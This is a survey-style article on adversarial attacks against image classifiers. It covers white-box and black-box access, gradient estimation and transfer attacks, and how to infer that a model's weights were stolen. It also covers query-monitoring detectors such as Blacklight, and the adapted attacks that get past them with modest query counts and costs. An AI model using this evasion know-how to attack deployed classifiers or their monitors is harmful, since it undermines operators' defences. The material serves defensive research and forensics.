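# Telling white-box from black-box attacks on machine-learning models, and inferring that a model was stolen

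## Black-box access, white-box access and the inference to theft

A trained machine-learning model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its computations, and parameters (or weights), which are the numbers set during training. Many companies keep both on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface, or API, that takes a customer's input and returns only the model's output. An attacker with only this access has to work from the outputs. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate in private how the model will respond to any input, and attacks calculated this way may look different from attacks found by trial and error. If the parameters were meant to be secret, signs in an attack that somebody used them suggest that the model has leaked.

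The inference is weaker than it looks at first, mainly because several histories that involve no theft can end in the same attack.

### Degrees of access

Black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), represents this as an oracle, a function that takes an input $x$ and returns only $\theta(x)$, the output of the model with parameters $\theta$. The operator can have the oracle return a probability for every class or only the top label, and can limit the number of queries. White-box access means that the attacker has the architecture and the parameters. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters, or knowing which public model the operator started from.

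Definitions of white-box access differ on whether the attacker must know the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, so it classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as grey-box. A thief who copies a parameter file may well not get the training data with it, and does not need it for the attacks described below. The narrower definition, which requires only the architecture and parameters, therefore fits questions of theft better.

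### One classifier, attacked from both sides

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used about the simplest image classifier there is: a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The model has one weight per pixel and one constant $b$. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds everything up, and turns the total score into a probability, say of a 7:

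$$P(7 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

On ordinary images it gets 1.6% wrong.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, and the perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. To find a good perturbation the attacker wants a gradient. Training relies on a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, lists for every pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taken together, these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the signs:

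$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attack moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. In the digit classifier, the attacker can read the directions from the weights. For a 7, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, which lowers the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.25$ (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), these small changes add up to a drop of 196 times the average size of a weight. The classifier misclassified 99% of the altered digits, although people can still read them.

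For a deep network, the attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, the routine used in training, which works backwards through the network from the loss to the input. This requires the parameters but not the live service, so the operator sees nothing until the finished image arrives.

An attacker with black-box access can go after the same gradient by measuring it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this by nudging one pixel up and down by a small amount $h$ and comparing the outputs:

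$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $F$ is built from the confidence scores that the service returns, and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per pixel value: 1,568 for the digit classifier, and 536,406 for Inception-v3, a well-known network that takes 299 × 299 colour images. These queries yield only one gradient, and a strong attack may take hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries by updating a few pixels at a time and starting with the important ones. They reported results comparable to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, then among the strongest white-box methods.

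Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, got much further by dropping the pixel-by-pixel scheme. They added random noise patterns $\delta_i$ to the whole image and weighted each pattern by the score it produced:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, F(x + \sigma \delta_i)$$

with $\sigma$ setting the strength of the noise and $n$ far below the number of pixels. Against Inception-v3, and with each pixel allowed to move by at most 0.05, this forced a wrong class chosen in advance on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the service returned only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With bare labels it took 2.7 million queries to reach 90%, on 100 images. Ilyas and colleagues quote a commercial image service that charged about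 \$2.40 per thousand queries; at that price the three attacks cost roughly \$28, \$119 and \$6,500 per image. Costs have fallen since. NIST puts recent methods at typically under 1,000 queries.

A finished adversarial image does not necessarily show whether the attacker had white-box or black-box access, but the queries sent to the model beforehand might. To measure a gradient with only black-box access, an attacker repeatedly sends the same picture with tiny changes, and systems such as Blacklight look for these runs of near-duplicates.

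### Surrogates and transfer

A transfer attack can be computed without the target's parameters or queries to it. The attacker obtains or trains a surrogate model, computes a white-box attack on that model, and sends the result to the target. This is almost trivial for the digit classifier. Anyone can download MNIST and train a logistic regression on it, and since this kind of model has essentially one best solution for given data, most of the weights will have the same signs as the target's.

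Attacks transfer less reliably between deep networks, and how well they transfer depends on how alike the two models are. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) measured this on 19 public image classifiers from five architecture families. Perturbations computed on VGG networks caused a 96% error rate on a VGG network that was not used to compute them. With the same perturbations, the error rate on DenseNet networks was 52%, but those networks already misclassified 29% of the unaltered images. NIST cites work which found that models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries, which may explain why attacks transfer at all.

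Chen and colleagues call an attack prepared without any queries to the target model "no-box". It complicates the inference to theft, because an attacker with a stolen copy leaves the same trail at the API: one image, no trial queries, and sometimes success at the first attempt.

### From an attack to a leak

Written out, the inference to theft runs:

1. The attack appears to have used the model's parameters.
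2. The parameters were secret.
3. So they have probably leaked.

Defenders care whether a model has leaked because a leak changes what they can detect. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems whose current version dates from July 2026, includes a stage called AI attack staging, in which the attacker trains surrogates and prepares adversarial inputs. It notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to counter. According to its entry on white-box access, *Full AI Model Access*, an adversary may take the model away to build and check attacks offline, where the behaviour is hard to detect. Checking is the hardest step for black-box attackers to hide from defenders, though the *Verify Attack* entry warns that very few queries may be enough.

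A case study from ATLAS, reproduced in Prompt Risk DB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, describes a red team (people who attack a system to test its defences) that logged in to the network with a valid account, found the model file and the training data, and took both out by ordinary means. The team then built its evasive inputs offline with white-box optimisation, and used the exposed API only after that. Someone monitoring only the API would have seen the last stage of the operation but not the theft. When real thefts have come to light, the evidence has mostly been of other kinds, which a later section covers.

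### What else could explain the same attack

Step 1 fails if the attacker never had the parameters. Good gradient estimation can produce an image that looks like the product of a white-box attack, and an operator who keeps no query logs, or whose attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, will not be able to tell the difference. Transfer is the more serious alternative explanation because it leaves no queries to find. Transfer is also easier when the operator has built on public work. According to ATLAS, organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it further on private data, and public files sometimes include parts of the production model, which an attacker can use directly.

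Step 2 fails if the parameters were less secret than the operator supposed. Employees, contractors and customers may all hold them legitimately. Salem and colleagues point out that a model which runs on clients' own devices gives every malicious client white-box access. An attack by such a person uses the parameters and may be a crime or a breach of contract, but nobody had to break in and copy them.

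Model extraction means building an approximate copy of a model from its answers to queries. It is usually called distillation when the attacker trains a new model on those answers. Weight theft means copying the actual parameters without permission. The literature often fails to distinguish the two. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses "model stealing" for extraction and lists "stolen model" among the current terms for the resulting copy. The ATLAS entry on stolen intellectual property likewise covers both a model taken by exfiltration and one rebuilt through the API. The remedies are largely different, however, because extraction depends on what the API reveals and to whom, while weight theft points to a failure in storage, access control or staff.

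In a favourable case such as the digit classifier, extraction can recover the whole model. If the service returns exact probabilities $p$, then $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w^\top x + b$, so every answer is a linear equation in 785 unknowns. An attacker can solve for all of them by querying a blank image and then 784 images with one bright pixel each, which takes about half as many queries as the pixel-by-pixel gradient estimate. The attacker then has white-box access without having taken any file. Oh and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues (2016) with showing that this kind of equation-solving works on models other than neural networks.

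Extracting a deep network usually produces a substitute that behaves like the target but has different parameters. Salem and colleagues say that a successful extraction lets the adversary operate in a white-box setting, which is true for attacks on the substitute. An attack computed on the substitute is still a transfer attack when used against the target, though the substitute may resemble the target closely because it learned from the target's answers.

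### How much queries reveal about a model's insides

Oh and colleagues also tested whether black-box access can reveal details of a model that would normally require white-box access. They trained thousands of MNIST digit classifiers that differed in 12 attributes, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of the data used. They then trained what they call a metamodel, a classifier that predicts another model's attributes from its answers to a fixed set of queries. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of the digit classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others.

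With 100 ordinary digit images as queries and full probabilities as answers, the metamodel got the attributes right 73.4% of the time on average, against 34.9% by chance. It identified which portion of the data a model had trained on in 90% of cases, against 14.3% by chance. Queries optimised for the purpose raised the average to 80.1%. When the answers to ordinary images gave only the top label, the average was 39.5%, barely better than chance. When the classifiers under test differed systematically from those in training, for instance by being deeper, the best version kept between 70% and 92% of its advantage over chance. *DREAM* (2024), a follow-up, describes a more basic limit. The method trains its practice models on the same data as the target, which an outsider often lacks.

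On the 19 larger classifiers, the metamodel used 100 queries to identify the architecture family correctly 90.4% of the time (chance is 20%). Oh and colleagues then used its predictions to choose which family to attack. These attacks produced an error rate of 85.7%, compared with 82.2% for attacks aimed at several families at once and 100% for attacks computed on the target itself.

They conclude that it is hard to draw a line between white-box and black-box models. That seems right for architecture. An attack tailored to a particular family of networks is therefore poor evidence of theft, since the attacker could have learned the family from a hundred queries. But none of the 12 attributes is a weight. Knowing the family gained the attacker 3.5 percentage points, and having the parameters added another 14.3. On these numbers, someone with the file still does better than an informed outsider,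 and any signal of theft has to come from that difference.

### Putting numbers on the inference

Bayes' rule says how far a signal should move a belief. Write $T$ for "somebody stole the parameters" and $S$ for the signal. In odds form,

$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\neg T \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

The odds of theft after seeing the signal equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the model was stolen divided by the probability of the signal if it was not.

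Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 attacks on secret models follows a theft, and that the signal appears in 60% of those attacks and in 5% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so the signal raises the odds of theft from 1:999 to 12:999, a probability of about 1.2%. Out of 100,000 attacks, 100 follow a theft and 60 of these show the signal, but so do 4,995 of the other 99,900. Even a signal that sounds strong leaves theft very unlikely when the prior is this low.

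A second, independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the odds to 1,200:999, a probability of about 55%. That would justify an expensive investigation, but hardly an accusation.

Both inputs to the ratio deserve suspicion. Thieves will not always show the signal. HEART's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, a guide to testing image models, notes that white-box attacks can fail, and a thief may have no use for gradients in the first place. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 doubtful samples; the attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images and had not optimised anything. The 5% is shakier still. It is an average over all the rival explanations $R_k$, weighted by how common each one is:

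$$P(S \mid \neg T) = \sum_k P(S \mid R_k)\, P(R_k \mid \neg T)$$

A defender who measures the false-alarm rate on query-based attacks alone will have the wrong figure on the day a good public surrogate appears.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumed that the signals are independent, both among thefts and among the other cases. When they are not, the second ratio has to take the first signal as given:

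$$\frac{P(S_2 \mid S_1, T)}{P(S_2 \mid S_1, \neg T)}$$

If the second signal is just the first one measured in another way, its ratio given the first signal is 1 and the probability of theft stays at 1.2%. In an intermediate case, the second signal might appear in 50% of thefts and 0.5% of other cases, a ratio of 100 on its own. If all of its false alarms fall among cases that also set off the first signal, as could happen if a close public surrogate triggers both, its false-alarm rate given the first signal is 0.5/5 = 10%. Its ratio then drops to 50/10 = 5, and the probability of theft is about 5.7% instead of 55%.

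Dependence between the two signals can also strengthen the investigator's case. Gradient estimation tends to produce perturbations that fit the target closely, but only after many queries, while blind transfer needs no queries but tends to produce a looser fit. A close fit without prior queries could therefore be rarer under these two explanations than the separate false-alarm rates suggest, and the two signals together would then be stronger evidence than the product of their likelihood ratios implies. Neither signal can distinguish a thief from a licensed holder, since both would compute the attack from the same parameters. To tell them apart, the owner needs records of who holds a copy, or copies that differ from one holder to the next.

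## Blacklight: detecting the queries that a black-box attack needs

A query-based attack usually sends the model hundreds or thousands of slight variations on one picture. A defender can look for this repetition by comparing each query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone, which is called stateful detection. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) described the system that has become the usual baseline for later work.

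The queries are alike partly because of how gradient estimation works: a measured slope is only accurate if the measurements lie close together. The attacker's goal adds a further constraint. Starting from an ordinary image $x_0$, the attacker wants a final image $x_n$ such that

$$F(x_n) = L_t \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x_n - x_0 \rVert < \varepsilon$$

where $F(x)$ is the label the model gives to $x$, $L_t$ is the wrong label the attacker has chosen and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker will accept. Some attacks start from the original and push it towards the wrong label. Others, such as the Boundary Attack, start from a picture that really belongs to the wrong class and pull it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Either way the search ends up in a small neighbourhood. In attacks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Li,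 Shan and colleagues found that consecutive queries lay 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired ordinary photographs.

### From an image to a fingerprint

Blacklight reduces each image to 50 hashes rather than storing every query and measuring its distance to each new one, which took 23 minutes per query with a million stored ImageNet pictures. A hash function turns data into a number, so that identical data always give the same number and any change gives an unrelated one.

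1. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide. Most tiny changes disappear at this point.
2. It lays the values out in one long row, slides a window along it one value at a time, and hashes the contents of every window. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. With a window of 20 values this gives 3,053 hashes.
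3. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint. Since hash values are effectively random, this amounts to picking 50 windows at random, except that the same picture always yields the same 50.
4. It flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes also occur in the fingerprint of a single earlier query.

The defender mixes a secret random value into the hash function, so an attacker cannot work out in advance which windows will count.

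One altered value that crosses a bin boundary affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows. On average it therefore changes about a third of one hash in the fingerprint ($50 \times 20/3053 \approx 0.33$). More generally, if two images have $N$ windows each and differ in $D$ of them, the probability $Q(D)$ that Blacklight flags the pair satisfies

$$Q(D) \le \sum_{k=26}^{50} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}$$

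The right-hand side is the probability that more than 25 of 50 windows drawn at random are shared. The two fingerprints have about 45 hashes in common if a tenth of the windows differ, and about five if nine tenths differ. The threshold of 25 is about 20 away from both, which is why one setting worked for very different images.

### Results against ordinary attacks

Li, Shan and colleagues protected four classifiers, trained on MNIST digits, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran five attacks on each, from 100 starting images (50 for ImageNet), with up to 100,000 queries per attack. Two of the five are versions of NES, the noise-averaging attack of Ilyas and colleagues.

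| Attack | What the model returns | Average queries before detection | Share of attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 2–3 | 97.6–99.4% |
| NES, label-only | Top label | 2–6 | 95.2–98.9% |
| ECO | Scores | 2 | 99.6–100% |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | 6–7 | 96.4–98.3% |
| Boundary | Top label | 19–48 | 61.6–94.9% |

The ranges cover the four classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack finished, and when it also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within the limit. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. That is a good rate, but a service with a million queries a day could still reject up to a thousand legitimate ones. The test images were also unrelated to each other, which makes false flags easier to avoid than in much real traffic.

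Blacklight empties its store periodically, for instance once a day. An attacker could wait for each reset, but the fastest attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier would have needed 1,092 resets, or about three years at one a day.

Li, Shan and colleagues also simulated an attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query, which amounts to running a white-box attack and sending each step to the service. Carlini and Wagner's attack then finished after 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected every run. Projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, needed only 3.1 queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of the runs. Someone who has stolen the model and tests each step on the live service therefore leaves a very short trail of queries, but Blacklight has nothing to compare if the thief works offline and sends only the finished image.

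### The detector that came before

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, had proposed the general approach a year earlier. Instead of hashing pixels they trained a neural network, the encoder, to map pictures that look alike to nearby points. They trained it on pairs of pictures to minimise

$$\lVert e_i - e_p \rVert^2 + \max\!\left(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert^2\right)$$

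The first term pulls together the encodings $e_i$ and $e_p$ of two similar pictures. The second pushes apart the encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$ of two different pictures until they are at least a margin $m$ apart. The measure is learned because rotating a picture by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, so an attacker could easily evade a plain pixel distance.

The detector keeps a separate history for each account. For each new query, it computes the average distance to the $k$ nearest earlier queries and raises an alarm if that average is too small. The operator then closes the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the alarm level so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it, and they measured success by how many accounts an attacker would have to open.

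When Li, Shan and colleagues ran this detector next to Blacklight on CIFAR-10, it also detected every attack, but only after 52 to 54 queries, and it flagged less than 2% of the queries. Attackers who continued after detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, against 0% with Blacklight. The comparison is a little unfair to the older detector, which clears its history after each alarm and relies on account bans to stop the attack. With $k = 50$, the setting used in later tests, it needs about 50 earlier queries before the average is informative. An attack of 1,000 queries would therefore use up about 20 accounts, and whether that deters attackers depends on the price of an account.

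### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that stateful defenses such as Blacklight are much weaker than results against ordinary attacks had suggested. Each time a detector rejects a query, it reveals a little about which queries it counts as similar, and an attacker can adjust to that.

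They adapted six attacks and tried them on four detectors. Against Blacklight, the unmodified attacks never succeeded, while the adapted ones succeeded in 81% to 99% of attempts on CIFAR-10, 38% to 100% on ImageNet and 73% to 100% on a set of celebrity faces. The extra effort was modest. NES went from about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to about 1,500 on one protected by Blacklight, and at the prices of commercial services the added queries cost \$1 to \$18. Unmodified attacks beat the account-based detector of 2019 at least 98% of the time, with between 2 and 21 accounts.

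Making the detector stricter did not help much. When Feng and colleagues set Blacklight to flag weaker matches too, its false positive rate on about a million images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to say how far this problem is unavoidable. They considered detectors that compute some features of each image and flag pairs whose features are close. Suppose the features stretch distances by a factor of at least $K_L$ and at most $K_U$, ordinary images lie a distance $M$ apart on average, and the attacker adds random noise $\delta$. If the detector flags pairs of ordinary images at a rate $\alpha_{fp}$, its detection rate is at most

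$$\alpha_{det} \le P\!\left(\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right)$$

More noise lowers this ceiling, and tolerating more false positives raises it. But the ceiling only drops noticeably below 100% once the noise is about as large as the distance between unrelated images, and the queries in ordinary attacks were at least 20 times closer together than that. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the trade-off but is little help in estimating its size.

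Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector that hashes coarser visual features. In every setting, catching more attack queries meant flagging more ordinary images. On ImageNet, both detectors became much worse once the noise exceeded 1% of the pixel range.

The adapted attacks still took between about 145 and 3,300 queries each on CIFAR-10. The detector rejects some of these queries, and the attack learns from the rejections, but enough get through for the attack to succeed. If the operator kept the logs, they contain the whole run of queries, which matters more to an investigator than the attack's success rate.

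### Judging the whole sequence

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses these leftovers in a system that links each new query to the most similar earlier one, gradually building a graph. An attack repeatedly sends a cluster of queries around one point, then moves to the next, so its graph grows like a tree. Ordinary queries mostly stay unconnected. A statistical test discards the harmless graphs, and a neural network trained on graphs classifies the rest.

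In one of their examples, 97.4% of the queries in an adapted attack individually passed Blacklight's check, but the graph revealed the attack. Across four datasets, the adapted attacks of Feng and colleagues succeeded 4.08% of the time against the new system, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The new system detected attacks after about 20 queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran four attacks at once and hid them among normal traffic. The system found 97% of the attack queries when the attacks started from the same image and 94% when they did not.

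Their test used video, where successive frames are nearly identical, a case the earlier false-positive rates had left out. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames, while the graph-based system flagged 0.23%.

The system is weakest against very short attacks. Two of the adapted attacks still succeeded 18% and 20% of the time on CIFAR-10, because they finished within ten queries for some images and the system only examines graphs of more than 15. The adapted attacks exploit detectors that compare queries one at a time, but nobody in this study designed an attack to disguise the shape of the graph, so 4.08% is probably optimistic.

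In June 2026 a different clue appeared, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, by Lee, Fang and Chang. Soft labels are the probabilities a model assigns to the classes. In an attack each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift over time. In a run of stills from a security camera it just fluctuates. The detector first collects runs of at least 15 similar queries, using a looser and partly random similarity check. It then applies the Ljung–Box test to the probabilities in each run:

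$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. The detector flags the run when the probability that independent values would produce a $Q$ at least as large as the one observed is below 2.5%.

Across five attacks, the new detector found an average of 100% of the attack queries. Its average false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for Blacklight. The paper defines this rate in one place as a share of benign queries and in another as a share of flagged queries, so it is safer not to compare these figures with other studies. Out of 100 runs of camera stills, Blacklight flagged 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings, while the new detector flagged none. The new detector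 needed 20 to 45 queries on average to identify an attack.

The evidence on adapted attacks is thin. Lee and colleagues tested the new detector against two of them, using 20 images per dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. Their versions of the attacks may have been weak, since both also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues also left out NES, which sends a batch of independently perturbed copies before each step. Such a batch looks much like the harmless noisy copies that the second test is supposed to let through.

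These systems have moved from comparing single queries to comparing patterns, and the later ones are clearly better at telling an attack from a video. But figures for the same system can differ widely between studies. On ImageNet, Li, Shan and colleagues reported that Blacklight flagged 94.9% of the Boundary Attack's queries, while Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 3%. Different attack settings may explain the gap. An operator should measure the miss rate on its own service before drawing conclusions from a lack of alerts.

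### What a missing trail shows

Suppose an adversarial image fools a model on the first attempt, and the operator finds no similar earlier queries. The attacker may have had the model's parameters, but there are several other possible explanations.

| How the attacker made the image | Alarm from a stateful detector | Similar queries in complete logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query-based attack | Almost always | Yes |
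| Query-based attack over many accounts | Likely with a shared history, uncertain with one history per account | Yes, once the operator pools the accounts |
| Query-based attack adapted to the detector | Usually some, but too few to stop the attack | Yes, but less alike |
| Transfer from a public surrogate | None | None |
| White-box attack on a copy, stolen or licensed | None | None |
| The same, with steps tried out on the live service | Likely if the attacker sends every step | A few |

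The last column shows why it matters whether "no trail" means no alarms or no attack queries in the logs. A detector can raise no alarms, or a few that nobody connects, while the logs record many attack queries. Finding no such queries in the logs rules out more, but only if the logs cover all accounts and go back far enough. A system that deletes its fingerprints every day does not provide such a record. If the same model also runs at another provider, the queries may be in that provider's logs.

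Searching afterwards is easier than detecting live, because the investigator already has the final image and only has to look for similar queries. At Blacklight's stricter setting, a false-positive rate of 0.9% would produce 9,000 false alarms in a million live queries, but only about a 1% chance of a spurious match for a single known image. An investigator can therefore use a much looser definition of similarity than a live detector, which should catch some of the adapted attacks.

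Even a perfect search cannot tell apart the cases in the two rows marked "None" twice. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged from the start that monitoring queries cannot detect attacks that make none. Training a surrogate on the target's answers is an intermediate case, because it leaves queries in the log that need not resemble the final image.

Finding a trail of queries can be much stronger evidence against theft than finding no trail is for it, as some invented figures show. Suppose that among successful attacks without a theft, 60% are query-based and 40% are transfer attacks, and that the operator misses the trail of one query-based attack in ten. Suppose also that 5% of thieves leave a trail because they test on the live service. The operator then finds a trail in 5% of the attacks that follow a theft and in 54% of the others, so finding one cuts the odds of theft by a factor of about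 11. The operator finds no trail in 95% and 46% of cases respectively, so finding none raises the odds by a factor of only 2.1. If 1 attack in 1,000 follows a theft, finding no trail raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

If adapted attacks hide the trail 80% of the time instead of 10%, the ratio falls to 1.08, and a missing trail is almost no evidence of white-box access. If the operator never overlooks a trail, the ratio rises only to 2.4, because transfer attacks still leave none. Even perfect detection therefore cannot make a missing trail strong evidence.

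Making transfer attacks harder would help more. Li, Shan and colleagues combined Blacklight with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples from several networks. A transfer attack on their CIFAR-10 classifier then never succeeded, but they tested only one transfer method, from 2017. If such training blocked nine in ten of the transfer attacks in the invented example and did not affect the other attacks, the likelihood ratio of a missing trail would rise from 2.1 to about 6. To rely on the higher figure, an operator would have to repeat the test with the best surrogates available at the time of the attack.

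## Reading the attack method and the attacked model from an adversarial image

An investigator with no useful query logs still has the adversarial image. Somebody made its perturbation by running a particular algorithm on a particular model, and both may have left a recognisable pattern in the pixels. In symbols,

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \delta = \mathcal{A}(x, \theta, \epsilon)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the adversarial one, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\mathcal{A}$ the attack algorithm, $\theta$ the parameters of the model it ran on and $\epsilon$ the permitted strength. The investigator has $x'$ and wants to know $\mathcal{A}$, or something about $\theta$.

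DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a programme on this problem in July 2020 called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED). It covers falsified video, audio and text as well as attacks on models. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), DARPA planned to develop algorithms that identify the "toolchain" behind an attack, the tools and processes that produced it, and then to build databases of known toolchains to support attribution. On its programme page, *RED*, DARPA claims only that knowing the tools may help to identify an adversary.

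*Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a monograph on the field, contrasts reverse engineering of deceptions (RED) with the work of Oh and colleagues, who inferred a model's design by querying it. In RED, the investigator does not know which model the attacker used and cannot query it.

### Naming the algorithm

Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, trained a network to sort images into 13 classes. One class held unaltered ImageNet photographs. The other twelve held photographs altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD), using different step sizes and numbers of steps. Half of these attacks targeted a ResNet50 and half a VGG16, two standard image networks.

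Goebel and colleagues gave the classifier only the attacked image, in one of three forms. It chose the right class 92.8% of the time from the raw pixels, 76.6% from pixels filtered to keep only sharp local differences, and 83.5% from counts of how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side.

The confusion matrices, which list how often each true class received each label, show that most errors with raw pixels involved the weakest attack, an FGSM step that changes each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. The classifier mistook 24.4% of these images made on the VGG16 for untouched photographs, and it attributed 20.6% of those made on the ResNet50 to the VGG16. For the PGD attacks, it named the wrong network at most 0.4% of the time.

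The other two inputs gave very different results on the same attacks. After the filter, the classifier wrongly attributed to the VGG16 61.8% of the PGD images made against the ResNet50 with the largest steps and most iterations. With pair counts, it wrongly attributed 74.8% of the weakest VGG16 attacks to the ResNet50. So the images carry a trace of the network, but a classifier can easily miss or misread it, and an investigator should want several classifiers to agree.

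Goebel and colleagues also tried to estimate the attack's settings, including values they had left out of training. The number of steps was 8, 12 or 16, and their estimates had a typical error of 3.4 to 4.2. Always guessing 12 would have given an error of about 3.3 if the three values were equally common. They did better on step size, with typical errors of 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for always guessing the middle value.

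### Working without the original image

*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) measures how much not having the original image hurts a defender's ability to identify the attack. The study attacked one ResNet50 with five methods: FGSM, two versions of PGD, the Square attack, and a patch attack, which alters one confined region instead of limiting the size of the change. It used four strengths for every method except the patch attack, giving 17 classes.

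Nicholson and Emanuele trained a classifier on the true perturbations, and it identified the class 99.4% of the time. Part of this task is easy because several of the attacks limit how much any single pixel may change and mostly use the full allowance, so the largest change in the perturbation reveals the attack's strength. When they gave the same kind of classifier the attacked images instead, accuracy fell to 54.84% and varied a great deal between training runs.

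The true perturbation is available only to someone who can subtract the original image from the attacked one. A defender usually has just the attacked image and has to estimate the original as some $\hat{x}$. The subtraction then gives

$$x' - \hat{x} = \delta + (x - \hat{x})$$

which is the perturbation plus whatever the estimate got wrong about the picture. If the attacker moved each pixel by only one or two brightness levels, the second term can easily swamp the first.

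Nicholson and Emanuele estimated the original image by compressing the attacked one with JPEG, which discards fine detail that tends to include the perturbation. They then subtracted the compressed image from the attacked one and called the result a fingerprint. Classifiers trained on these fingerprints reached 85.05% accuracy. A second method, which reconstructed the image from a random sample of its pixels, reached only 55.39%.

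The 85% figure depends on how finely the classes divide the attacks. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker versions of one PGD attack, accuracy fell to 72.11% on the JPEG fingerprints but only to 97.18% on the true perturbations. An attacker who uses the smallest perturbation that works is therefore harder to identify, especially when the defender doesn't have the original image.

In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a denoising network to reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible, but the attacked model gave the restored image the same label as the original only 42.8% of the time. Evidently, a denoiser can keep the average pixel error small and still leave in, or distort, the part of the perturbation that fools the model. Gong and colleagues therefore also trained the network so that a classifier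 would respond to the restored image as it does to the original, and to the reconstructed attack as it does to the real one.

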